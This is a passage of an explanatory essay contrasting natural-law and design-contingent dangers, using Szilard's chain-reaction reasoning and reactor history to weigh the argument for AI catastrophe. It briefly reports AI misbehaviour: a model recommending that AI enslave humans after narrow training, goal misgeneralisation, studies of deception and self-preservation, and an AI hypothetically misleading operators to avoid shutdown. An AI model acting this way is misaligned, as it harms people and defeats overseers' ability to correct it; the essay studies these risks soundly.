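# Natural-law dangers and design-contingent dangers: does AI risk reasoning resemble Szilard's?

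## Two kinds of technological danger

Some technological dangers come from physics and chemistry, and others from the way people build things. Engineers cannot change how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases, but the developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system choose how to train it, and different training can produce different behaviour.

This contrast bears on an analogy from the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reasoned that a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on an industrial scale, and perhaps make a bomb possible. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei on which atomic bombs and power reactors rely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*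 that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they treat Szilard as a precedent. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of the book's online supplement, they draw the moral that a person can sometimes realise a technology is possible, and so know before everyone else that a drastic change is coming. (They disown a cruder moral, that every remote possibility of death deserves worry.)

Szilard's argument and the argument for AI risk are both a priori in a loose sense. Each uses general principles and existing science to reach a conclusion about a technology that nobody can yet observe. But Szilard's principles were about neutrons, which behave the same way for everyone, while an argument about what a superhuman AI would aim at may be partly an argument about how people choose to train it.

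### Carbon monoxide and heaters

A *natural-law danger* follows from laws of nature and the properties of materials, whatever designers prefer. A *design-contingent danger* is present in some workable designs of a technology but not others. Home heating has examples of both.

Carbon monoxide is a colourless, odourless gas found in the fumes of burning fuel. It is poisonous mostly because it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, 200 to 250 times as strongly as oxygen does, according to the review *Carbon Monoxide as a Molecular Modulator of Ischemia–Reperfusion Injury*. No manufacturer can make carbon monoxide less poisonous. Accidental poisoning by the gas kills more than 400 Americans a year, not counting deaths in fires, according to the CDC's *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Basics*.

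A heater's design determines whether it releases carbon monoxide into a bedroom. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Small space heaters* advises against using unvented fuel-burning heaters indoors because of the risk of poisoning. A vented heater sends its exhaust outside through a wall or ceiling, a sealed-combustion heater also draws in its air from outdoors, and an electric heater burns nothing. All three heat the room without releasing exhaust into it, so poisoning in the bedroom is a design-contingent danger, even though the gas's effect on a sleeper is a natural-law danger. Better designs can save many lives without changing the chemistry. *Carbon monoxide poisoning in Denmark with focus on mortality* recounts that poisonings dropped markedly after Europe adopted carbon-monoxide-free town gas and catalytic converters for cars.

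A safer design must be workable to count under that definition. A heater that never lights is safe, but it doesn't count because it can't heat anything.

Whether a danger is avoidable also depends on how broadly one defines the technology. Burning fuel always makes fumes, so they are unavoidable in fuel-burning heaters. They are avoidable in heaters generally, because electric heaters make none. Similarly, harmful aims might be unavoidable in AI systems trained by today's methods but avoidable in other kinds of machine. Or they might come with high intelligence however it is produced. People who disagree about whether the danger is inevitable may have different classes of machine in mind.

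### What a chain reaction is

An atom's nucleus consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Because a neutron has no charge, a nucleus doesn't repel it, so the neutron can enter. When a nucleus of uranium-235 (a form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium) absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two smaller nuclei and releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. These products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus and neutron did. The missing mass, Δm, leaves as energy according to Einstein's formula E = Δmc², where c is the speed of light. Because c² is so large, one split produces tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one atom of carbon.

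The fresh neutrons can go on to split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on. That is a chain reaction. Physicists describe its growth with the multiplication factor, k: the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, then after n generations it has

Nₙ = N₀ × kⁿ

and nearly everything turns on which side of 1 the value of k falls. With k at 1.01, a thousand generations multiply the neutrons about 21,000 times. With k at 0.99, a thousand generations leave roughly one neutron in 23,000. A generation can last as little as a ten-millionth of a second.

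The laws of physics fix the average number of neutrons and the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits. But k, the average number of further splits each split causes, also depends on design. Neutrons can escape from a small lump of uranium or be absorbed by nearby materials, and builders choose the size of the lump and what surrounds it.

### How an AI model gets its behaviour

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and other programmers can read them line by line. The core of a modern AI model, by contrast, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a huge number of times.

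The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model mostly learns to predict the next fragment of text. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on examples they have picked, or by using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human preferences, or from automatic checks where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics.

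Developers choose the data, the network and the scoring rule, but they don't write the behaviour, which comes from the weights. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their description of AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell what behaviour they will produce. The book compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

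*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. A chess program aims to win in the sense that it reliably defends its pieces and sets traps, and having an aim in this sense does not imply feelings or consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in the training signal distinguished the two aims.

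A misaligned agent can be harmless, like one that walks to the wrong end of a game level. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might keep even a seriously misaligned system under control with good enough safety measures. They graded 19 experimental studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in models released up to mid-2025. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Much of that evidence came from artificial test settings.

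### Four claims

Arguments about dangerous technology tend to run four claims together:

1. The danger is possible.
2. The danger occurs if someone builds a certain thing.
3. Someone will build that thing.
4. Nobody will prevent the harm.

Carbon monoxide shows the difference between what can happen and what usually does. A charcoal grill burning in a closed room produces the gas, which can kill people. These are facts of chemistry and hold every day of the year. People do sometimes bring grills indoors, and in some of those cases there is no alarm and nobody opens a window. Deaths number only in the hundreds because usually nobody brings a grill indoors, or there is an alarm or someone opens a window.

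A forecast of catastrophe needs the second, third and fourth claims together, and their probabilities multiply:

P(harm) = P(someone builds it) × P(it is dangerous, if built) × P(nobody prevents the harm, if it is built and dangerous)

If each of the three factors were 90%, for example, the product would be about 73%. If any one of them were 50% instead, the product would be about 40%. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain therefore has to defend a probability close to 1 for every factor.

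Szilard's insight concerned claims 1 and 2. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, then a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. In 1933 he didn't know which element, if any, would do this. Nobody could have predicted from facts about neutrons whether a government would pay for a bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument. Their central thesis, which Kraus quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds artificial superintelligence (AI that outthinks humanity as a whole) "using anything remotely like current techniques". This combines claim 2 with claim 4, because everyone would die only if the system had aims that conflict with human survival and succeeded in achieving them. The phrase about current techniques also restricts the thesis to certain designs. Read literally, it leaves open that a superintelligence built very differently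 would be safe. They defend claim 3 separately, arguing that companies are already trying to build such systems, have strong profit motives, and face no known physical barrier.

Kraus accepts that the danger is real enough to worry about, but finds the rest of the chain unproven. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, which bears on claim 2, or whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Intelligence is not the same as power, and tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would put obstacles in the system's way. Public alarm or new regulation before the first superhuman system appears could also change whether anyone builds it and how well prepared people are. Kraus doesn't think any of this vindicates the sceptics, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

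### Depending on design without being under control

A danger can depend on design even when developers can't reliably choose a safe design. Dependence only means that different choices would have led to different results, as the number on a die depends on the throw even though the thrower can't choose a six. To control a danger, designers need to know beforehand which choices lead to it, or notice the bad result while they can still do something about it. Heater manufacturers have this control because they understand combustion, and a household detector will catch what they miss. Some experts hold something close to the view that AI developers can simply pick the safe design. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, told TIME in the interview *Yann LeCun* that designers could hard-wire objectives so that a system cannot break its guardrails.

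AI developers "cannot fully predict or control" what behaviours a model will exhibit, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, a habit that depended entirely on design but that nobody had intended. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff eventually traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward tended to score answers containing the creatures above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Yet as the habit grew during training with the Nerdy setting, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it.

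*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with higher stakes. Language models trained to write insecure computer code also behaved badly in a broad range of ways unrelated to code. An earlier paper on the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that after such training GPT-4o gave malicious advice and recommended that AI enslave humans. The misalignment did not appear when the researchers added a benign reason for the insecure code to the training data, such as a lesson in computer security, which makes it highly design-contingent. The effect still surprised the researchers, and Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a mature science of alignment that can predict when an intervention will cause misaligned behaviour.

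Both episodes are also somewhat encouraging, because developers who looked for a cause found one they could act on. Correcting faults after they appear works when people can see and survive them, but the correction can come late. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the goblins reappeared in that model.

People can also control a danger well when it comes from a natural law. Nobody can make carbon monoxide less toxic, yet millions of people sleep safely above gas furnaces. The kind of danger therefore doesn't determine how likely the harm is, but it does affect what someone has to show to argue that the harm will occur. If an AI system's aims depend on how its developers train it, is the inference to AI catastrophe weaker than Szilard's inference about the chain reaction?

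However, a safer design can cost more. The U.S. Department of Energy notes, for example, that the less expensive vented heaters burn air from the room, while the safer sealed ones draw it from outside. If a safer AI design also costs more, or performs worse, hardly any developers may choose it, even if all are free to. Competition might then make an avoidable danger almost as certain as one that follows from physics.

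## What physics let Szilard conclude, and what it left open

Physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy thirty years before Szilard thought of a way to get it out. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, although nothing in it is burning. As Badash, Hodes and Tiddens recount in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), the press was soon claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator. But unlike a burning grain of gunpowder, which lights its neighbours, a radium atom that breaks up does not set off the next one. Radium's energy comes out over thousands of years, and nobody could find a way to speed up the release.

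Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had another reason for doubt. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in his laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing fast protons at them. Each split released a great deal of energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so accelerating them took far more energy than the splits released. In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking "moonshine". With those qualifications he was right, since the means then available were machines like Cockcroft and Walton's.

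Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and remembered it as a flat dismissal. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled crossing Southampton Row in London when it occurred to him that neutrons might do what protons could not. He told the story decades later, and Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) notes some room for dispute about the exact day. It is also unclear whether Szilard already had a multiplying reaction in mind or only a self-sustaining one.

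In its finished form the inference has four steps, and they differ a lot in how well anyone could support them in 1933:

1. *A nucleus holds far more energy than a chemical bond.* This was established. The heat of radium showed it, and so did precise measurements of atomic masses, combined with Einstein's formula.
2. *A neutron can easily enter a nucleus.* This was established too, though only just. James Chadwick had identified the uncharged neutron in 1932.
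3. *If some element gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs, a large enough mass of it will sustain a chain reaction.* This is a conditional claim, and it is close to pure arithmetic and geometry.
4. *Such an element exists.* This was a guess about an unknown fact.

The conditional includes the words "large enough" because neutrons arise throughout a lump of material but escape only through its surface. Doubling the lump's width gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. If each absorbed neutron yields two new ones, a large enough lump will keep enough of them inside to sustain the reaction, but no lump is large enough if each yields less than one.

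This answered Rutherford's objection about energy use. Nobody would have to supply a new projectile each time, because the reaction would produce its own. According to Ord, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934, which suggests that anyone who put the known pieces together could have reached the conditional.

### Eighty doublings

Nobody in 1933 could calculate the energy for a real element, but the sum is simple with modern figures for uranium-235. Suppose that one nucleus splits, that its neutrons split two more, that those split four, and that no neutrons go to waste. After 80 doublings, a single generation contains

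2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ splits

and all the generations up to that point add up to about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains

(1,000 ÷ 235) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms

so 80 doublings are roughly enough to split the whole kilogram. Each split releases about 200 million electronvolts (MeV), which is 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. (The electronvolt is a unit for the energy of single particles. Burning one carbon atom releases about four of them.) Splitting every nucleus therefore releases

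2.6 × 10²⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules

A thousand tons of TNT release about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so splitting every nucleus in the kilogram would release as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. A real explosion releases less, because it blows the material apart before every nucleus has split.

The doublings matter as much as the 200 MeV from each fission. After 70 doublings, less than a thousandth of the kilogram has split, and nearly all the energy comes from the last ten.

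Szilard could see that the stakes were high without knowing uranium's particular numbers. If each step of some other reaction released only 1 MeV, the yield per atom would still be hundreds of thousands of times that of burning carbon. But two conditions depended on the element: the reaction had to release energy rather than absorb it, and for a bomb it also had to run fast enough to explode.

### The wrong elements

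Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so splitting it should have released energy. Szilard supposed that the nucleus held together until a neutron disturbed it. He told the physicist Patrick Blackett that someone should assemble a large mass of beryllium to see whether it would sustain a chain reaction. Blackett replied that the Russian government might pay for such fantastic ideas, but nobody in England would.

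Szilard reasoned correctly from the published masses, but the mass given for helium, one of the pieces beryllium was expected to split into, was wrong. Hans Bethe later found the mistake, and beryllium turned out to be stable.

In March 1934, while he still thought beryllium could sustain a chain reaction, Szilard began filing the patent applications that set out the laws of such a reaction, including the idea of a critical size. He assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He warned the government of a small but real possibility of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", as Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). The warning had little effect. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute, commissioned research that its *New report* summarizes. The report concludes that the patent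 neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

In the first application, Szilard wrote that a chain carried by neutrons alone would need an element heavy enough for its parts to fly apart with a release of energy, and he gave uranium and thorium as examples. He chose uranium because it emits alpha particles (small fragments made of two protons and two neutrons). This shows that uranium is unstable, but not that a neutron can break it in two, so the passage is less prophetic than it looks, even though uranium was the right answer.

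In an interview with Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes Szilard's patent as claiming that if a certain nuclear phenomenon existed, one could use it to build a chain reaction. Szilard imagined that a neutron would make an atom radioactive and that the atom would then release another neutron or two. Some of his proposed reactions would have released no energy, others needed particles made of two or four neutrons stuck together, and no experiment supported any of it. Wellerstein thinks that people who considered Szilard a bit of a crank in 1934 may have been right. That seems a fair judgment of the proposed mechanisms but a rather harsh one of the conditional claim, which was true whether or not Szilard could name an element that satisfied its condition.

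Szilard next planned to work through all 92 known elements. He thought the job so boring that he meant to hire someone else to do it, and he asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann to find him £2,000. Weizmann tried but couldn't raise the money. The last candidate was indium, which seemed to form more radioactive varieties under neutron bombardment than it should have. Two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, explained this without any splitting, and Szilard gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work.

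That same month in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split uranium. Ord writes that Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realizing it, because they mistook the fragments for new, heavier elements. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and sent a telegram on the 26th to save his patent.

Szilard had a good physical reason for his excitement. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. If uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and splits into barium and krypton, for example, the two fragments have 144 neutrons between them, while the heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton have only 132. Szilard concluded that the fragments must emit some of these extra dozen or so neutrons. However, a nucleus can also reduce a surplus by turning neutrons into protons through ordinary radioactive decay. Neutrons that change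 in this way can't split other nuclei, so someone had to measure how many neutrons the fragments emitted.

To test whether fission releases neutrons, Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium shipped from England. He had found in 1934 that radium's gamma rays knock neutrons out of beryllium. These neutrons are slow, so if they went into uranium and fast ones came out, the fast ones had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn tried this at Columbia University in New York and saw the fast neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi, by then at Columbia, confirmed the result with a different design, and a French team led by Frédéric Joliot found the neutrons independently.

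The exact number of neutrons per fission was harder to determine. The Columbia physicists estimated about two, which, in Weart's judgement, made a chain reaction look only barely possible. Joliot's team estimated 3.5, and the true figure is about 2.5.

If each fission had released an average of 0.9 neutrons, Szilard's conditional would still have been true, but no lump of uranium of any size would have sustained a chain reaction. The danger is a natural-law one because the laws of physics fix that number. Yet nobody in 1933 could have derived it from the laws they knew, and nobody had thought of fission.

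### Fermi's ten per cent

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies moves directly from the street crossing of 1933 to an exchange between Szilard, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. Szilard had asked Rabi to talk to Fermi about the chain reaction. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it, and that a pneumonia patient whose doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying would get excited about it.

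Yudkowsky and Soares ask where Fermi got his number ("On what physical argument?") and suggest that the idea may simply have felt crazy to him.

The exchange took place more than five years after the street crossing. In Szilard's own account, Fermi was calling remote the possibility that neutrons "may be emitted in the fission of uranium", which nobody could have said before fission was discovered. The exchange probably happened between 26 January and 2 February 1939. Szilard places it after a meeting in Washington where Fermi had raised the possibility, and before his own letter to Joliot on 2 February. *Enrico Fermi*, a page from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information, dates the conference where Fermi and Niels Bohr announced the news from Europe to 26 January. Weart also places the exchange in early 1939. The supplement gives no date, but at that point in the story it describes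 Hitler as Germany's "new chancellor", which fits 1933 and not 1939.

In 1933 scepticism about a chain reaction would have been easy to defend, because nobody knew of any reaction that gave off more neutrons than it took in. By late January 1939 uranium fission was a candidate, and the remaining question was how many neutrons it released. Fermi took the possibility seriously. By one account that Weart passes on, he roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan. He then concluded that such an explosion would never happen, because a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons.

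Fermi had a physical argument about the number of additional neutrons released in fission, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible. A physicist who heard about the idea in Washington at the time recalled in a Web of Stories interview that nobody knew whether fission released any additional neutrons.

Yudkowsky had made the case against Fermi before, in the essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He quoted the whole exchange there, including the words about uranium fission, so his criticism doesn't depend on the wrong date. He argued that chain reactions were "the default projection from what was already known", and that finding them impossible would have meant learning a new fact of physics. But so would finding them possible, since no known law fixed the number of neutrons and a measurement of 0.9 wouldn't have contradicted anything. His criticism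 of Fermi's ten per cent figure is stronger. The fragments' surplus of neutrons made it likely that some would escape, so ten per cent looks low, and Szilard records no calculation behind it.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a defence they have heard from Fermi's admirers, that the earth would have exploded already if such reactions were possible. They treat this as an excuse invented afterwards, but Rutherford had used it about two decades earlier. Badash and colleagues quote a letter to a friend in which he wrote that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly at night. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the argument is poor against reactions that people arrange on purpose, though it is decent against chain reactions that start by themselves in ordinary rock. Neither Szilard nor Weart reports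 that Fermi relied on the argument.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that required. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions, including not publishing the results. Ord has noticed the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, where some AI researchers call it conservative to assume progress won't be faster than expected, while safety specialists call it conservative to assume it will be.

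Fermi was also partly right about the bomb. He, Bohr and the French team all thought one was unlikely for many years to come. Weart considers this entirely correct for the only kind of bomb anyone then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

Yudkowsky and Soares's moral about knowing before everyone else fits 1939 better than 1933. In 1933 Szilard knew only that a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed. Once Hahn's result became public, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, by Ord's account. Szilard had been thinking about it for five years, so he already knew what to measure and what to fear.

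### Igniting the air, and Castle Bravo

The bomb programme produced another, far more alarming forecast of danger from physics. In the summer of 1942 a group led by Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether a fission explosion could set off nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on earth. It might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, and the heat from that might ignite the surrounding air, spreading the reaction across the planet.

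As with neutrons, the burning would spread only above a threshold, where each heated region passed on enough energy to ignite the next. If too much energy leaked away, the burning would die out. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. The group immediately did further calculations, which convinced everyone, including Teller, that the reaction could not sustain itself and had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions. Neither the first nuclear test, in July 1945, nor any later test ignited the atmosphere.

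Ord credits the scientists with checking but is uneasy about how they did it. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the calculations, and the people who made them had strong reasons to want the project to go ahead. German leaders may have had even less reassurance. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer when he asked whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty.

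Ord's main evidence that good physicists can get such a calculation wrong is Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb (one that gets much of its energy from fusion). The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The scientists at Los Alamos expected only lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, so they predicted a yield of 5 megatons, about 350 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. But lithium-7 also reacted, and it contributed more energy than lithium-6. The explosion was three times as large as predicted and the largest the United States ever set off. It spread radiation over a much wider area than planned and caused an international incident.

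The scientists at Los Alamos had left a reaction off their list, but they hadn't got any law of nature wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this kind of risk in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of their supplement. They admire Fermi for predicting how the first nuclear reactor would behave, but add that an unknown effect like the one at Castle Bravo could have surprised him too.

It is easier to be right that at least one of many possibilities is dangerous than that none is, because the first claim doesn't require a complete list of them. Szilard needed only one element that could sustain a chain reaction. He could be wrong about beryllium and indium, and never think of fission, and uranium would still make his conclusion true. The physicists who ruled out igniting the air needed every possible reaction to fail, so one they had overlooked could have proved them wrong.

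Ord argues that with all of humanity at stake, the chance of a major error in the 1942 calculation should have been below one per cent. He doubts that it was, because the Castle Bravo team made a major error despite spending much longer on their calculation and knowing more about fusion. His worry is reasonable, but its importance depends on the safety margin. If an overlooked reaction tripled the energy supplied by fusion, the air still wouldn't ignite if it lost energy ten times as fast as the calculated supply, but it would if it lost energy only twice as fast.

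## How reactor design changes a danger fixed by physics

Better engineering can make a reactor much safer, because a reactor kills people when it fails and its builders want to prevent accidents. This doesn't apply to a nuclear bomb, which can't be made harmless because it is built to kill people.

Misaligned AI is closer to a reactor accident than to a bomb, because its developers would not want any harm it did in pursuing its aims. Deliberately using AI as a weapon is a different problem, more like dropping a bomb. People also compare AI with the bomb because governments raced to build the bomb despite its dangers. That comparison is about whether people will build something dangerous, so it could hold even if reactors are the better guide to how AI goes wrong.

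The reactor comparison also has weaknesses. A capable enough AI system with aims of its own might mislead its operators and try to stop them from shutting it down, which an overheating reactor doesn't do. Reactor accidents have also left plenty of people alive to study them, whereas the catastrophe Yudkowsky and Soares predict would leave no survivors, like the burning atmosphere that Teller worried about in 1942.

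### Late neutrons

Operators raise a reactor's power by letting k go slightly above 1, hold it steady by bringing k back to 1, and shut the reactor down by pushing k below 1. They change k by moving control rods, which contain a material such as cadmium that absorbs neutrons. Operators could not move the rods quickly enough if every neutron came out the instant a nucleus split.

When uranium-235 nuclei split, more than 99% of the neutrons are released almost instantly. Physicists call these prompt neutrons. About 0.65% come later, from fragments that first have to decay. These delayed neutrons appear about 13 seconds after the split on average.

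Suppose that operators raise k to 1.001. Power then grows as

P(t) = P₀ × e^(t/T), with T = average neutron lifetime ÷ (k − 1)

where P₀ is the starting power and e is about 2.72. In BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a lecture from Brigham Young University, a prompt neutron lasts 0.00021 seconds on average before something absorbs it. If all neutrons were prompt, T would be 0.00021 ÷ 0.001 = 0.21 seconds. With delayed neutrons, the average lifetime is

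0.9935 × 0.00021 + 0.0065 × 12.8 ≈ 0.083 seconds

and T is about 83 seconds.

| At k = 1.001 | Prompt neutrons only | With delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Average neutron lifetime | 0.00021 s | 0.083 s |
| Time for power to double | 0.15 s | 58 s |
| Growth in one second | 117-fold | 1.2% |

Only about one neutron in 150 is delayed, but the delay is about 60,000 times the lifetime of a prompt neutron, so delayed neutrons account for nearly all of the average neutron lifetime.

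The averaging works only while the reaction needs its late neutrons. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 0.9935 × 1.001 ≈ 0.9945 in each generation, so they would die out without the late ones, and the reaction has to wait for those. Once k passes 1 ÷ 0.9935 ≈ 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing on their own, and the reactor is called prompt critical. *Stable Period Equation*, a page from a reactor-physics handbook, explains that growth speeds up smoothly as k approaches this point, so nothing abrupt happens there. But a reactor that even comes close is likely to suffer damage.

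A bomb's chain reaction ends within millionths of a second, long before the delayed neutrons appear. Physics fixes the fraction of neutrons from uranium-235 fission that are delayed, but the design determines whether the chain reaction depends on them to keep going.

### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi relied on this margin on 2 December 1942, when his team started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a disused court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. The reactor was a stack of graphite bricks, many containing lumps of uranium. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones do. Cadmium strips in the pile kept k below 1 until Fermi was ready to raise it.

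Fermi knew roughly when the pile would become critical (reach k = 1) because his team took measurements as they built it. A few uranium nuclei are always splitting on their own, and the closer k is to 1, the more the pile multiplies the neutrons they release. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity to get a number that would reach zero at the critical size. It was 390 at the 15th layer of bricks, 98 at the 41st and 9.5 at the 54th. Extrapolating the curve gave zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped building at the 57th.

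On the day, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it should with k below 1. Then Fermi asked him to pull it out another foot. "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off," he told Compton, according to *Time Out for Lunch*, and it did climb without levelling off. The pile reached a k of about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

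In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) says Fermi stopped the reaction after less than five minutes, and Fermi's own report gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium removed. The formula above gives 96 seconds for k = 1.0006, which is between the two reported doubling times. With prompt neutrons alone and the same textbook lifetime, the pile's power would have doubled about four times a second.

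The run ended at about half a watt, barely enough for a small light bulb.

### Chernobyl and TRIGA

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type that slows its neutrons with graphite, as Fermi's pile did, and removes heat with boiling water. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so k can rise. More power then makes more steam, which raises k again. In a reactor that relies on water to slow its neutrons, boiling usually lowers k, because less water is left to slow them.

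In an RBMK, the effect of losing cooling water depended on the state of the core. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that losing all the water would have lowered k with fresh fuel but raised it with the mix of older fuel found in normal running. The increase would have been four to five times the delayed share of neutrons, which is the margin between critical and prompt critical. In the design documents, boiling was wrongly expected to lower k in normal running.

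The control rods had a separate fault. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when operators pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water remained underneath the graphite. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, and k briefly rose in the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction, and the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

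On the night of the accident, the crew were running a test on a turbine. The power had dropped far below the planned level, and they had pulled out almost all the rods to keep the reaction going. They didn't know that this strengthened the boiling effect. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. As the turbine slowed, four of the pumps it powered also slowed, and more of the cooling water boiled. Nobody knows for certain what started the final surge, but the IAEA's advisers think inserting the rods probably contributed decisively. Course notes from nuceng.ca (2004) attribute the explosion to prompt-critical growth.

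Thirty years earlier, a group of physicists in San Diego had designed a reactor that responds to heat in the opposite way. Edward Teller led the group, which a new company called General Atomic had brought together for the summer of 1956. Freeman Dyson, one of its members, recalls in Web of Stories' *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics* that Teller wanted a reactor that couldn't blow up even if a crowd of schoolchildren got into the control room. According to *TRIGA research reactors* (Fouquet, Razvi and Whittemore, 2003), the reactor had to settle down to a steady power without melting any fuel, even if someone instantly removed every control rod. The group wanted safety "guaranteed by the laws of nature", so alarms and automatic rods were not enough, since people can switch them off.

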